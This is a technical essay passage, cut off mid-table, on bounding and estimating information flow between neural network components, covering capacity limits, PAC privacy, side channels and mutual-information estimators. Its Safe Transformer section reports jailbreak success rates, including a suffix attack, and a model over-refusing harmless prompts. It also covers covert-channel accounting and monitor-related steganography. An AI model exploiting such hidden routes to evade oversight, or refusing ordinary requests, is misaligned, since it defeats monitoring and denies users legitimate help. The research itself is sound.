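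These experiments show that rounding need not hurt performance, but they don't demonstrate a capped transformer, because Liu and colleagues rounded only the messages in the last two layers. The earlier layers still exchanged real-valued vectors. Liu and colleagues also warn that rounding helps only where communication between the parts matters for the task, and that too small a codebook can leave the network unable to express what the task requires.

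### Limits set by noise

A designer who wants to keep real-valued messages can limit them with noise, as with the cart's danger score. The formula for that score assumed a power of at most 1. For any average power P (the signal's mean square), each number carries at most

½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits.

The proof uses the fact that, among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, ½ log₂(2πe × variance). The information that gets through is the entropy of the received number minus the entropy of the noise. The received number has a variance of at most P + σ², so this information is at most ½ log₂[(P + σ²)/σ²].

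Suppose the message has 32 coordinates, each with independent noise and a signal-to-noise ratio P/σ² of 15. Each coordinate carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits, so the whole message carries at most 64 bits. This limit is the same if the designer caps only the combined power of the 32 coordinates, because the sender transmits the most information by spreading the power equally.

Without a cap on power, the sender can learn to overcome the noise by amplifying its signal. Multiplying the signal by 100 raises P by a factor of 10,000 and adds about 6.6 bits per coordinate. A cap on average power holds only for the inputs used to compute the average, so clipping is safer. If the system clips every coordinate to the range from −1 to 1, P cannot exceed 1 on any input, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.26 then limits each coordinate to about 2 bits. The receiver must also be unable to predict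 the noise. If both components draw their random numbers from the same seed, the receiver could in principle learn to subtract the noise.

Capping the sender's weights is a weaker substitute. Foggo and Yu (2020), in *On the Maximum Mutual Information Capacity of Neural Architectures*, calculate the most information that a noisy linear layer can carry when the squares of its weights sum to at most F. For independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, their result simplifies to

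(N/2) log₂[1 + F/(Nσ²)],

where N is the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller. With N = 32, σ = 1 and F = 480, this again gives 64 bits. But the calculation takes the distribution of the inputs as given, and an attacker who can feed in larger numbers gets a stronger signal through the same weights.

### Choosing the noise for a black box

For a complicated component, nobody may know how strongly the output varies with the data it should protect. Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, find out by simulation. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.) Suppose a hospital wants to publish some statistics about its patients. It draws many datasets at random, runs the same procedure on each, and records how the outputs vary. It then adds Gaussian noise to the real output, with more noise in the directions where the simulated outputs varied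 more. If Σ_out and Σ_noise are the covariance matrices of the output and the noise, then

I(data; output + noise) ≤ ½ log det(I + Σ_out Σ_noise⁻¹).

When the output is a single number, this is the Gaussian formula again. The procedure can be anything, since the hospital only needs to run it.

For example, suppose the output has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and the hospital allows leakage of half a nat (0.72 bits). Xiao and Devadas's recipe gives noise variances of 12 and 4. The bound is then 0.39 nats, within the allowance. A coordinate that never varied would need no noise. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) treats the formula as a Gaussian stand-in for the true mutual information, so the method may add more noise than necessary.

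The limit in nats restricts what an attacker can achieve. If an attacker has a 1% chance of identifying a record by guessing, one nat of leakage can raise that chance to at most 36%. This bound holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows both the procedure and the distribution of the data.

This guarantee assumes more than a codebook's does. The hospital has to know the distribution of its data, and it needs a separate calculation for an attacker who knows more about the records. The output must stay within a known range. The hospital also estimates the covariance from a finite number of simulations, so the limit holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99%. Most importantly, the limit is an average over the assumed distribution, so it would be of little use against the prankster, who chooses the cart's pictures deliberately.

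In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) deal with the first assumption by creating the distribution themselves. They form 128 overlapping subsets of the data, with each record in exactly half of them, and train a model on each subset. They pick one subset at random as the real one, and the secret is which one they picked. For each user query, the system runs all 128 models and sets the noise according to how much their outputs differ. It adds the noise to the output of the model trained on the real subset and releases the highest-scoring label. If all the outputs are the same, they reveal nothing about which subset is real, so no noise is needed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the system reached 87.79% accuracy with leakage limited to 2⁻³² nats per query.

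Other researchers have extended this approach to language models. *PACZero* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning by reducing each update to signs and using none of the budget on steps where the candidate datasets agree. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, apply it to generating text one token at a time, and keep 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning on private data at 2⁻³² nats per token. They also planted a string in the private data. The model still produced the string at essentially the same rate under a budget where an observer could no longer tell whether the real subset contained it. The budget limits information about which records the hospital used, but it doesn't limit what the model may repeat.

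### Architectures that narrow or cut the flow

Some designs limit the flow by changing which parts of a network can communicate. In an ordinary transformer, every position can read from every other. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replace these pairwise links with a few shared memory slots. The modules compete to write to the slots, and all of them then read the result. In one test the network had to follow several bouncing balls, and the researchers scored how cleanly it separated one ball from another, with 1 as a perfect score:

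| Communication | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Pairwise links | 0.28 |
| 2 slots | 0.15 |
| 4 slots | 0.49 |
| 5 slots | 0.92 |
| 8 slots | 0.89 |
| 10 slots | 0.35 |

A moderate limit helped a lot here, but two slots were worse than no limit at all, and a designer could hardly have known in advance that five would work best. On a harder video task, the gain over an ordinary transformer was only about half a percentage point. As with the robot's visual tokens, the design limits the number of vectors, not the number of bits. Rounding each slot would limit the bits too. Five slots of eight segments each, with a 512-entry codebook, would carry at most 360 bits per step. Liu and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

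*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) inserts a discrete layer halfway up a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At each position the layer holds one safety bit and several free bits. The researchers trained an encoder on 36,000 prompts to set the safety bit to 1 for safe prompts and 0 for unsafe ones. They then trained the upper half of the model on pairs of examples with the same prompt, one with the safety bit set to 1 and a helpful answer, the other with the bit set to 0 and a refusal. An operator can read the safety bit or set it by hand. Setting it to 0 made the model refuse everything, and setting it to 1 made the model behave much like the original.

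| Test | Original model | With the discrete layer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 42.0% | 99.5% |
| Harmless prompts answered | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 24.1% | 2.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 46.2% | 41.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 36.1% | 24.0% |

The gain in safety is real, but the model became less useful. The harmless prompts in this test deliberately resemble harmful ones, and the model refused two thirds of them, including a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The paper's abstract reports a jailbreak success rate of 0 to 0.7%, but in the detailed results the rate reaches 20.4% when attackers append a suffix to questions from one benchmark. Fine-tuning the original model on the same helpful answers lowered its mathematics score only to 33.6%, so most of the drop in that score seems to come from the new layer and its training.

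The safety bit is a useful switch, but the number of bits in the discrete layer does not cap the flow of information between the two halves of the model. When the model runs, it draws the free bits at random, so they carry no information about the user's question. Yet the model gives the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" whatever the free bits are. The question must therefore reach the upper half by another route, and the generation procedure contains one. The lower half's real-valued hidden states enter the next block directly, as the queries with which it looks up the discrete code.

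A designer can also remove a connection altogether. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) considers a company whose employees may each see only some of its code. The researchers divide the training data into security domains and train a separate small module, called an expert, on each. When an employee asks a question, the system chooses among the experts that the employee may use and combines their outputs. The choice must not depend on forbidden data either, so the researchers could not follow the usual practice of training the selection step on all the data.

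Their standard is non-interference, which requires the probability of every possible output to stay exactly the same if all the data an employee may not see were replaced. The capacity from forbidden data to output is therefore zero for every question. Compared with a model trained only on public data, the system improved perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 38% on forum posts and 44–62% on code, and it added at most 1.9% to the response time when the experts ran in parallel. The drawback is that nobody benefits from data outside their own permissions. Training one expert per domain would also become too expensive with millions of domains, such as one for each user of a public service.

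Cutting works here because the employee doesn't need the forbidden data. The cart's planner does need to hear from the camera.

### Adding up rounds and side routes

A limit per message says little about a channel that stays open all day. In the system of Zhu and colleagues, the limits add up over all the questions that users ask. The table gives the resulting upper bound on an attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a given record was in the real subset, where 50% is a coin toss:

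| Questions asked | Limit of 2⁻¹⁶ nats each | Limit of 2⁻³² nats each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% | 50.00% |
| 100 | 52.8% | 50.01% |
| 10,000 | 76.9% | 50.11% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 51.08% |

A limit that looks strict for one question may thus guarantee nothing after a million.

Adding the capacities of several messages gives a safe bound on their total leakage, but adding their measured mutual informations may not. Suppose a sender transmits a random bit, and then transmits a secret bit, flipped if the random bit was 1. Each message alone carries zero bits about the secret, but together they reveal it completely. The two mutual informations add up to 0, while the two capacities add up to 2 bits, which covers the 1 bit that leaked. Xiao and Devadas warn about this problem when several releases depend on the same data. Zhu and colleagues solve it for attackers who choose each question based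 on earlier answers. After every answer, their system calculates what an ideal attacker would now believe about the secret, and sets the amount of noise for the next answer accordingly. They prove that the limits then add up even against such an attacker.

The length of a message can carry information too. If the cart's network always sends exactly ten symbols, the limit is 30 bits. If it may send anything from zero to ten, there are about 1.23 billion possible messages, and the limit rises only to 30.2 bits. But a designer who checks the symbols and ignores the length misses up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. When language models exchange text, designers can use typed fields and length limits to limit the channel's capacity.

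A symbol's arrival time can carry more information than the symbol itself. Suppose one symbol is due every 100 milliseconds and the planner can detect its arrival to the nearest millisecond. The arrival time can then take 100 values and carry up to 6.64 bits, more than twice as much as the symbol. The cart's current planner is a short list of rules that don't use arrival times, so it gets no information from them, but a trained planner might well learn to use them.

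Information can also flow through side connections, such as shared memory, debugging fields and the hidden states that bypass the Safe Transformer's discrete layer. Foggo and Yu point out that the capacities of parallel channels add up. A single unlimited route alongside the official one therefore removes the limit.

Proponents of fixed capacity reply that the designer should count every route. For the cart, the count might look like this:

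| Route from the network to the planner | Limit per message |
|---|---|
| One of eight symbols | 3.00 bits |
| Arrival time, to the nearest millisecond | 6.64 bits |
| An 8-bit confidence score that a programmer added for debugging | 8.00 bits |
| Total | 17.64 bits |

At ten messages a second, this comes to about 635,000 bits an hour, of which the symbols alone account for 108,000. Once the designer has listed the routes, some of them can be closed. Deleting the confidence score removes 8 bits per message. A buffer that releases one symbol at each clock tick removes the timing route. If no symbol has arrived by the tick, the buffer can send "unknown object", so that silence does not become a ninth symbol.

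The buffer could also allow the symbol to change at most 200 times an hour. This would lower the limit from 108,000 to about 2,350 bits an hour, counting both the timing of the changes and the new symbols. But a flickering lamp might use up the allowed changes and leave the cart stranded, so this kind of limit can make the system less reliable.

The count covers only the routes that someone has thought of. The proof by Zhu and colleagues assumes that the attacker learns about the secret only from the released answers, so a designer has to check that this is true of the actual machine. Tiwari and colleagues were careful to include the moment at which the output ends in their definition.

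The count usually overstates the flow through the routes it includes. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani could estimate their system's leakage directly because their secret has only 128 possible values, and their estimate was about 17% of the total from their accounting. An overcount is harmless if the designer only needs a ceiling, but a designer who wants to know how much information actually passes has to measure it.

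## The case for measuring what passes: mutual-information estimators

Suppose the cart's planner is a trained network, and the vision network sends it 1,024 half-precision numbers per picture, which can hold up to 16,384 bits. Those numbers might carry only the 3 bits needed to identify which of eight things lies ahead, with the rest constant or random, or they might carry enough to identify the patient in the picture. Counting routes and symbols cannot distinguish these cases because the format is the same in both. Proponents of measurement would record many messages, together with whatever they might reveal (the patient's name, for example), and estimate the mutual information between the two.

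Mutual-information estimators work on an existing system without retraining it. They also pick up relationships that simpler statistics miss. For example, if the message is the input number with its sign chosen by a coin toss, the correlation between input and message is zero, even though the message reveals the input's absolute value. In *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) prefer mutual information to correlation because it captures non-linear dependence.

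The formula for mutual information requires the probabilities of inputs, messages and input-message pairs, but the designer has only samples. Estimators differ in how they work around this and in whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate the true value.

### A pair of numbers with a known answer

It helps to try each method on a case where the truth is known. Let the input x be a standard Gaussian number and the message be m = 0.8x + 0.6ε, where ε is independent standard Gaussian noise. Then m also has a variance of 1, and its correlation with x is ρ = 0.8. For two Gaussian numbers,

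I(x; m) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats,

which here is −½ ln 0.36 = 0.511 nats, or 0.74 bits. The formula for a noisy channel gives the same answer with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.64/0.36. Researchers often test estimators on 20 such pairs side by side, which carry 20 times as much.

### Counting cells and neighbours

The simplest method divides the range of each variable into cells and uses the share of samples in each cell as its probability:

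Σ p(i, j) ln [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))].

Here p(i, j) is the share of samples with x in cell i and m in cell j. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, point out that coarse cells lose information and fine cells make the shares unreliable. With only two cells per variable, positive and negative, x and m fall on the same side 79.5% of the time, and the estimate is 0.19 nats instead of 0.51 even with unlimited data. If the cells are so narrow that each of 1,000 samples has its own row and column, the estimate is ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, whether or not x and m are related.

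Kraskov and colleagues let the data set the scale instead. Researchers call their estimator KSG, after the authors' initials. For each sample, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other sample, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their gap in x and their gap in m. It then counts how many samples lie closer than that in x alone (n_x) and in m alone (n_m). With N samples, the estimate is

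ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_m + 1)].

The function ψ is close to a logarithm. For a whole number n, ψ(n) equals −0.577 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). Suppose there are 100 samples, k = 1, and one sample has n_x = 5 and n_m = 3. That sample contributes −0.577 + 4.600 − 1.706 − 1.256 = 1.06 nats to the average. When x and m are closely related, samples that are near in x are usually near in m too, so the counts stay small and the estimate is high.

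KSG uses one distance to estimate the entropies of x, of m and of the pair. If they were estimated separately, the three estimates would work at different scales, because a sample's nearest neighbour is farther away in the joint space than in x alone, and their errors would not cancel when combined. In simulations, Kraskov and colleagues found that KSG gave zero for independent variables, apart from random fluctuations, with every distribution they tried, but they have no proof that it always does.

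The method assumes that the density is constant in the small region around each sample. With a message of 1,024 numbers, even the nearest neighbour is usually far away, so the assumption becomes doubtful, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

### Training a critic

For long messages, researchers often train a critic that gives each pair of input x and message m a score f(x, m) to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. If the critic succeeds, the messages must carry information about the inputs. The Donsker-Varadhan formula uses the scores to calculate a lower bound on the mutual information, in nats.

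To derive the bound, take any critic and use it to reweight the shuffled pairs, whose distribution is p(x)p(m):

q(x, m) = p(x) p(m) e^f(x, m) / Z.

Z is the average of e^f over shuffled pairs, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The divergence of the true distribution from q cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ average over true pairs of ln [p(x, m) / q(x, m)].

Putting in the definition of q and splitting the logarithm gives

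0 ≤ average of ln [p(x, m) / (p(x) p(m))] − average of f + ln Z,

with all the averages over true pairs. The first of them is the mutual information. Therefore

I(x; m) ≥ (average of f over true pairs) − ln (average of e^f over shuffled pairs).

The two sides are equal when q matches the true distribution, which happens when f is ln [p(x, m) / (p(x) p(m))] plus any constant. A poor critic loosens the bound, but the bound still holds as long as the averages are exact.

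Now try the critic f = 0.5xm on the Gaussian pair. Over true pairs xm averages 0.8, so the first term is 0.4. Over shuffled pairs the average of e^(a·xm) is 1/√(1 − a²), which is 1.155 for a = 0.5, and its logarithm is 0.144. The bound is 0.4 − 0.144 = 0.256 nats, half the true value. Changing a from 0.5 to 0.55 raises it only to 0.260, because the critic has the wrong shape. The ideal critic is

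f = 0.511 + 2.222xm − 0.889(x² + m²).

Over true pairs, x² and m² each average 1, so the last two terms of f add up to 1.778 − 1.778 = 0 on average, and f averages 0.511. Over shuffled pairs, e^f averages exactly 1, so the logarithm of that average is 0. The bound is therefore 0.511 nats, which equals the true mutual information.

Belghazi and colleagues use a neural network as the critic and call the method MINE. At each step they draw a batch of true pairs and a batch of shuffled ones, compute the bound, and adjust the network's weights to raise it. The gradient from a small batch is biased because the bound takes the logarithm of the average of e^f. They reduce this bias by keeping a running average of e^f over many batches.

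Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that once samples replace the exact averages, the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The logarithm of a sample average is on average too low, and the formula subtracts it, so the estimate is on average higher than the exact bound. In an extreme case, the critic is f = 0.9xm and each estimate uses a single shuffled pair. The logarithm of e^f is then f, which averages zero over shuffled pairs, so the estimates average 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 nats. The true mutual information is 0.511 nats, and the exact bound for this critic is −0.11. More samples shrink the error, and *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) notes that MINE becomes a lower bound in the limit of large samples. But the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the mutual information.

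Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, make the estimate steadier by clipping e^f to a fixed range in the second term. With clipping, the formula is no longer guaranteed to stay below the true mutual information, even when the averages are exact.

The NWJ bound, which takes its name from Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, gets rid of the logarithm. Since ln Z is never larger than Z/e,

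I(x; m) ≥ (average of f over true pairs) − (average of e^(f−1) over shuffled pairs).

Sample averages give unbiased estimates of both terms, so for a fixed critic the expected value of the estimate is a true lower bound. A single estimate can still exceed the true mutual information. The critic must also be tested on pairs it was not trained on, since it may score well on its training pairs by memorising them. For the same critic, this bound is looser, and f = 0.5xm now gives −0.02 nats. The critic also has to learn the right constant, and adding 0.86 to every score brings the bound back to 0.256 nats.

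InfoNCE sets the critic a multiple-choice test. Given K true pairs, it has to pick out the message that belongs to each input:

I(x; m) ≥ average of ln [ e^f(xᵢ, mᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ, mⱼ)) ].

The correct message is one of the K terms in the sum, so the ratio cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With a batch of 64, a 40-bit leak would register as 6 bits at most. But the estimates vary much less from batch to batch. Poole and colleagues also mix InfoNCE with NWJ, using a weight α between 0 and 1 that raises the limit to ln(K/α). For a batch of 64 and α = 0.01, the limit is 12.6 bits, but the estimates vary more.

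A critic that takes the input and message together has to run once for every pairing of an input with a message, which is 262,144 runs for a batch of 512. A design that uses separate networks for the input and the message, then multiplies their outputs, needs 1,024 runs.

### Bounds from above

To show that the flow is small, the designer needs an upper bound on it. Computing that bound requires knowing p(m|x), the probability that the sender produces each message m for a given input x. A designer who adds noise of known strength knows this distribution, because the network's output and the noise level determine it.

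The information bottleneck's rate penalty is one such bound. Poole and colleagues replace its reference distribution with one built from the other inputs in the batch:

I(x; m) ≤ average of ln [ p(mᵢ|xᵢ) / ((1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠i} p(mᵢ|xⱼ)) ].

Including j = i in the sum and dividing by K turns the same expression into a lower bound. The designer therefore gets an upper and a lower bound from the same samples, without training another network. However, the bounds can be too far apart to be useful when the message carries a lot of information and the batch is small.

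Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, propose a simpler upper bound:

(average of ln p(m|x) over true pairs) − (average of ln p(m|x) over shuffled pairs).

In the Gaussian example, the squared gap between m and 0.8x averages 0.36 over true pairs and 1.64 over shuffled ones. The bound is (1.64 − 0.36) / (2 × 0.36) = 1.78 nats, which is valid but about 3.5 times the true mutual information. The bound is exact only when x and m are independent.

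Often nobody knows p(m|x), particularly when x is something like a patient's name. Cheng and colleagues then train a network q(m|x) to replace it, and the guarantee becomes conditional. Write q(x, m) for p(x)q(m|x). The estimate then exceeds the mutual information by exactly

D(p(x)p(m) ‖ q(x, m)) − D(p(x, m) ‖ q(x, m)).

CLUB is an upper bound only if the true pairs diverge from the learned model no more than the shuffled pairs do. A badly trained model can violate this condition. If q has learned a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the matching variance of 0.72, the estimate is 0.22 nats, less than half the true value. If q ignores x, the estimate is zero no matter how much information the message carries.

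Cheng and colleagues show that when the condition fails, the error is still smaller than the average divergence of p(m|x) from q(m|x), so it is small if the model fits well. But the designer cannot compute that divergence without knowing p(m|x), and so cannot easily check that a reported "upper bound" is actually an upper bound.

### Learning the densities

Another approach is to learn the probability densities and put them into the definition. Song and Ermon describe a version with three separately trained models:

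average over true pairs of [ln q(x, m) − ln q(x) − ln q(m)].

Each model's average log-density falls short of the truth by a divergence, so the estimate equals

I(x; m) − D(p(x, m) ‖ q(x, m)) + D(p(x) ‖ q(x)) + D(p(m) ‖ q(m)).

The three errors need not cancel. The learned joint density implies a density for x alone, which usually differs from the q(x) that a separate model learned. The errors also depend on how hard the data are to model, and they can be large even when the mutual information is zero.

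For example, suppose x and m are unrelated and each consists of 1,000 independent standard Gaussian numbers. The models for x and m are perfect, but the joint model overestimates every variance by 20%. The estimate is then −15.7 nats, and the designer would notice the error because mutual information can't be negative. If the joint model were perfect and the other two made the same mistake, the estimate would be +15.7 nats, which would look like a serious leak.

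McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, use one model to estimate H(m) and another to estimate H(m|x), then subtract the second estimate from the first. Both are overestimates, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. But if the designer knows the first entropy exactly, the difference is a lower bound, like the decoder bound in bottleneck training. An engineer could arrange this by adding a random 8-bit code to every test picture and training a decoder to predict the code from the messages. Eight bits minus the decoder's average loss in bits is then a lower bound on the information the messages carry about the code.

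Newer methods avoid the mismatch by deriving all the densities from one model. Some use normalising flows, which are invertible networks that turn a complicated distribution into a simple one. Since reversible relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged, one flow can make x Gaussian and another can make m Gaussian without affecting the answer. If the results are also jointly Gaussian, their covariance matrices are enough:

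I(x; m) = ½ ln [det Σ_x × det Σ_m / det Σ_xm].

In the example, the three determinants are 1, 1 and 0.36, which again gives 0.511 nats. Foresti and colleagues explain that when the joint and single densities agree in this way, the error is at most the divergence of the true joint distribution from the model.

That divergence can be large. With the randomly flipped sign, a Gaussian input gives a Gaussian message, so the flows don't need to transform either one. The covariance is zero, so the formula gives zero, although the true mutual information is infinite.

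Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, allow for more complicated relationships. They transform x and m into variables u and w that are each spread uniformly. What remains is the vector copula, a density c(u, w) that describes only how the two sides depend on each other. The joint density is p(x)p(m)c(u, w), so

I(x; m) = average of ln c(u, w).

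Chen and colleagues train a flow for each side, convert the outputs to ranks, and fit the copula density c with a mixture of Gaussian copulas. They use held-out data to choose the number of components, up to 32. If the flows are perfect, the estimate falls below the truth by exactly the divergence of c from the fitted copula. Imperfect flows raise the estimate. They note that a critic also learns c, up to a constant factor, but with a flexible network whose complexity is harder to control.

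For images and language-model embeddings, they first compress each side to 16 numbers, so the estimate misses any leak that the compression discards.

### Following samples from one distribution to another

Diffusion estimators compare true and shuffled pairs while gradually adding noise to both. MINDE, as Foresti and colleagues describe it, learns the score of each distribution at every noise level, meaning the direction in which its log-density rises fastest and how steeply it rises. With a lot of noise the two distributions look alike and their scores agree. With little noise, the scores differ if x and m are related. The mutual information is approximately

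½ ∫ g(t)² × average of ‖s_true − s_shuffled‖² dt,

where g(t) sets how quickly the noise grows and the average is over noisy true pairs. For the Gaussian pair, let the noise variance grow at a constant rate of 1. Half the average squared difference is then 1.78 before any noise, 1.02 when the noise variance reaches 0.1, and 0.10 when it reaches 1. The area under the whole curve is 0.511.

The formula needs no density values, so it avoids the problem of separately learned densities that disagree. But because a squared difference cannot be negative, any disagreement between the learned scores makes the estimate too high when x and m are unrelated.

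InfoBridge applies the same idea to bridges, which are random paths with fixed endpoints. It learns the drift, or average direction of travel, along the paths for true pairs and for shuffled pairs. Its formula is exact, so the only errors come from sampling and from the learned drifts.

*FMMI* (Butakov, Semenenko et al., 2025) instead trains a network to move shuffled pairs until they are distributed like true ones. True pairs are less spread out because m partly depends on x, and the resulting fall in entropy is the mutual information. In the Gaussian example, one suitable movement keeps x fixed and changes m to 0.8x + 0.6m. This shrinks every area to 0.6 of its size, so entropy falls by −ln 0.6 = 0.511 nats.

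To train the network, they take a shuffled pair z₀, a true pair z₁ and a random time t between 0 and 1. The network sees t and the point (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁, and learns to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀. Once it has learned the velocity field v, the estimate is

I(x; m) = −average of div v,

where div v is the rate at which the field spreads nearby points apart. An exact calculation needs a derivative for every number in the pair. Butakov and colleagues instead multiply by random vectors, which gives the right answer on average at a cost that doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. A conditional version moves only one side of the pair, so it works in fewer dimensions. In their tests, this version used a twentieth as many training steps as MINDE and InfoBridge.

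### What each method needs and returns

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | Samples and a cell size | Neither bound; low with coarse cells, high with sparse data | Very low |
| KSG | Samples and a measure of distance | Neither bound | Low, no training |
| MINE | True and shuffled pairs, a critic | Lower bound with exact averages; neither in a finite sample | Trains one critic |
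| NWJ | Same as MINE | Lower bound on average for a fixed critic | Trains one critic |
| InfoNCE | Same as MINE, with large batches | Lower bound on average, at most ln K | Trains one critic, K² comparisons per batch |
| Leave-one-out bound | Known p(m\|x) | Upper bound on average | No training, about K² density values per batch |
| CLUB | Known or learned p(m\|x) | Upper bound if known; otherwise only if the learned model meets the condition | Up to K² density values per batch, plus training if learned |
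| Separate densities | Two or three density models | Neither bound | Trains each model |
| Flows and vector copulas | A flow for each side, a model of the dependence | Neither bound in general; vector copulas give a lower bound if the flows are perfect | Trains two flows and fits the dependence |
| MINDE and InfoBridge | Scores or drifts for true and shuffled pairs | Neither bound | Highest |
| FMMI | A velocity network | Neither bound | Between critics and diffusion |

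For the cart, the choice of estimator depends on what the designer wants to establish. A critic is a sensible first test of whether the 1,024 numbers reveal who the patient is, since a clearly positive lower bound on fresh data is evidence of a leak. To show that the numbers reveal little, the designer could permanently add noise of known strength to the message and use the leave-one-out bound on its information about the whole picture. By the data-processing inequality, that bound also limits what the message reveals about the patient's identity through the picture.

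## The case for other measures: what a receiver can use and what an observer can guess

All the methods above estimate Shannon's mutual information. Two groups of researchers argue that this is the wrong quantity for many purposes. One group, mostly in machine learning, objects that it counts bits no real receiver could extract. The other, mostly in computer security, objects that it is an average, so an observer can have a good chance of guessing a secret outright even when it is low.

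### What a limited receiver can extract

Suppose the cart's network adds the patient's name to each log entry, encrypted with the hospital's public key. There are 200 equally likely patients, so a name carries log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. The encryption mixes in random padding, so nobody can find the name by encrypting all 200 names and comparing the results. But the ciphertext still determines the name, which a computer with unlimited time could work out using the public key. The mutual information between name and log entry is therefore the full 7.64 bits, even though a clerk without the private key learns nothing from the entry.

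Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that depends on who is reading. The analyst first chooses a family V of predictors that the receiver could plausibly run. Each predictor f assigns probabilities to the possible values of the target. Then

H_V(target) = lowest average of −log₂ f(target) when f does not see the message

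H_V(target | message) = lowest average of −log₂ f(target) when f sees the message

I_V(message → target) = H_V(target) − H_V(target | message).

The last line is the usable information. Xu and colleagues require that a predictor can always ignore the message, so the usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only programs that don't have the private key and finish in a reasonable time, the encrypted name has almost no usable information.

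Usable information can be exactly zero with a smaller cipher. Suppose the target is one bit, "patient" or "staff", and the network sends it as in the earlier example, with a random key bit followed by the secret bit, flipped if the key is 1. The mutual information is 1 bit. But suppose the receiver can only add up weighted bits and convert the total into a probability. No weighted sum can represent the flipping rule, so the receiver's best strategy is to answer 50% every time. This gives a loss of 1 bit, the same as without the message, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

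If the designer inserts a component that undoes the flip and passes on the result, the same receiver can read the target directly. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Processing can therefore create usable information, which means that usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it explains why neural networks are useful. A network's layers cannot add Shannon information about what a picture shows, but they can make that information easier to read.

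The measure's dependence on the receiver is a drawback for a designer who wants a limit on information flow. Even if the figure is low for one receiver, the next component may be able to decode the information. If the hospital replaces the cart's rule list with a trained planner, someone has to repeat the measurement with a larger family of predictors.

Usable information can also exceed mutual information. In the Gaussian pair from the last section, m = 0.8x + 0.6ε. Suppose a receiver predicts m with a Gaussian whose mean is a linear function of x and whose variance is fixed at ½. Its loss is the squared error plus a constant. Seeing x cuts the average squared error from 1 to 0.36, so the usable information is 0.64 nats, while the mutual information is 0.511 nats. The usable information is larger because this receiver predicts m poorly without seeing x. Usable information cannot exceed mutual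 information if the receiver's family of predictors includes one that always predicts the target's true overall distribution, whatever the input.

A practical advantage is that the estimates come with error bounds. For linear predictors with bounded weights, and inputs and targets of length at most 1, Xu and colleagues' bound puts an estimate from 10,000 samples within 0.32 nats of the true value with 90% probability. With a million samples, the margin falls to 0.03 nats. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, although more complex families of predictors need more data.

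Other researchers have adapted the idea. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) applies it to text that machines read, using a version that scores one message at a time. The score is negative when a model would have predicted better without its input. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) allows any measure of success, such as the share of correct answers, in place of the logarithmic loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. For example, randomly shuffled pixels have high entropy but almost no learnable structure.

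### Probes and description length

Researchers often look for usable information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal state while the network stays fixed. A large probe can reach high accuracy by memorising, so accuracy, the obvious score, can be misleading.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score the probe by how far it compresses the labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have 1,000 of the cart's messages, and the sender also knows, for each one, whether the picture showed a child. The sender wants to transmit these 1,000 yes-or-no labels in as few bits as possible:

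1. The sender transmits the first 100 labels without compression, for 100 bits.
2. Both sides train the same probe on those 100 labels. The sender uses its predictions to compress the next 100, at an average of, say, 0.8 bits each, for 80 bits.
3. Both sides retrain on all 200 labels. The next 200 labels now take 0.5 bits each, for 100 bits.
4. After another round of training, the last 600 take 0.2 bits each, for 120 bits.

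The total is 400 bits instead of 1,000. A probe that learns the pattern from few examples gives a shorter code than one that has to memorise, even if both end up equally accurate. Voita and Titov also use a second kind of code, which also counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights.

They tested the method on ELMo, a language model from 2018. One probe predicted each word's part of speech. A control probe predicted a tag chosen at random but fixed for each distinct word, so it could succeed only by memorising.

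| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
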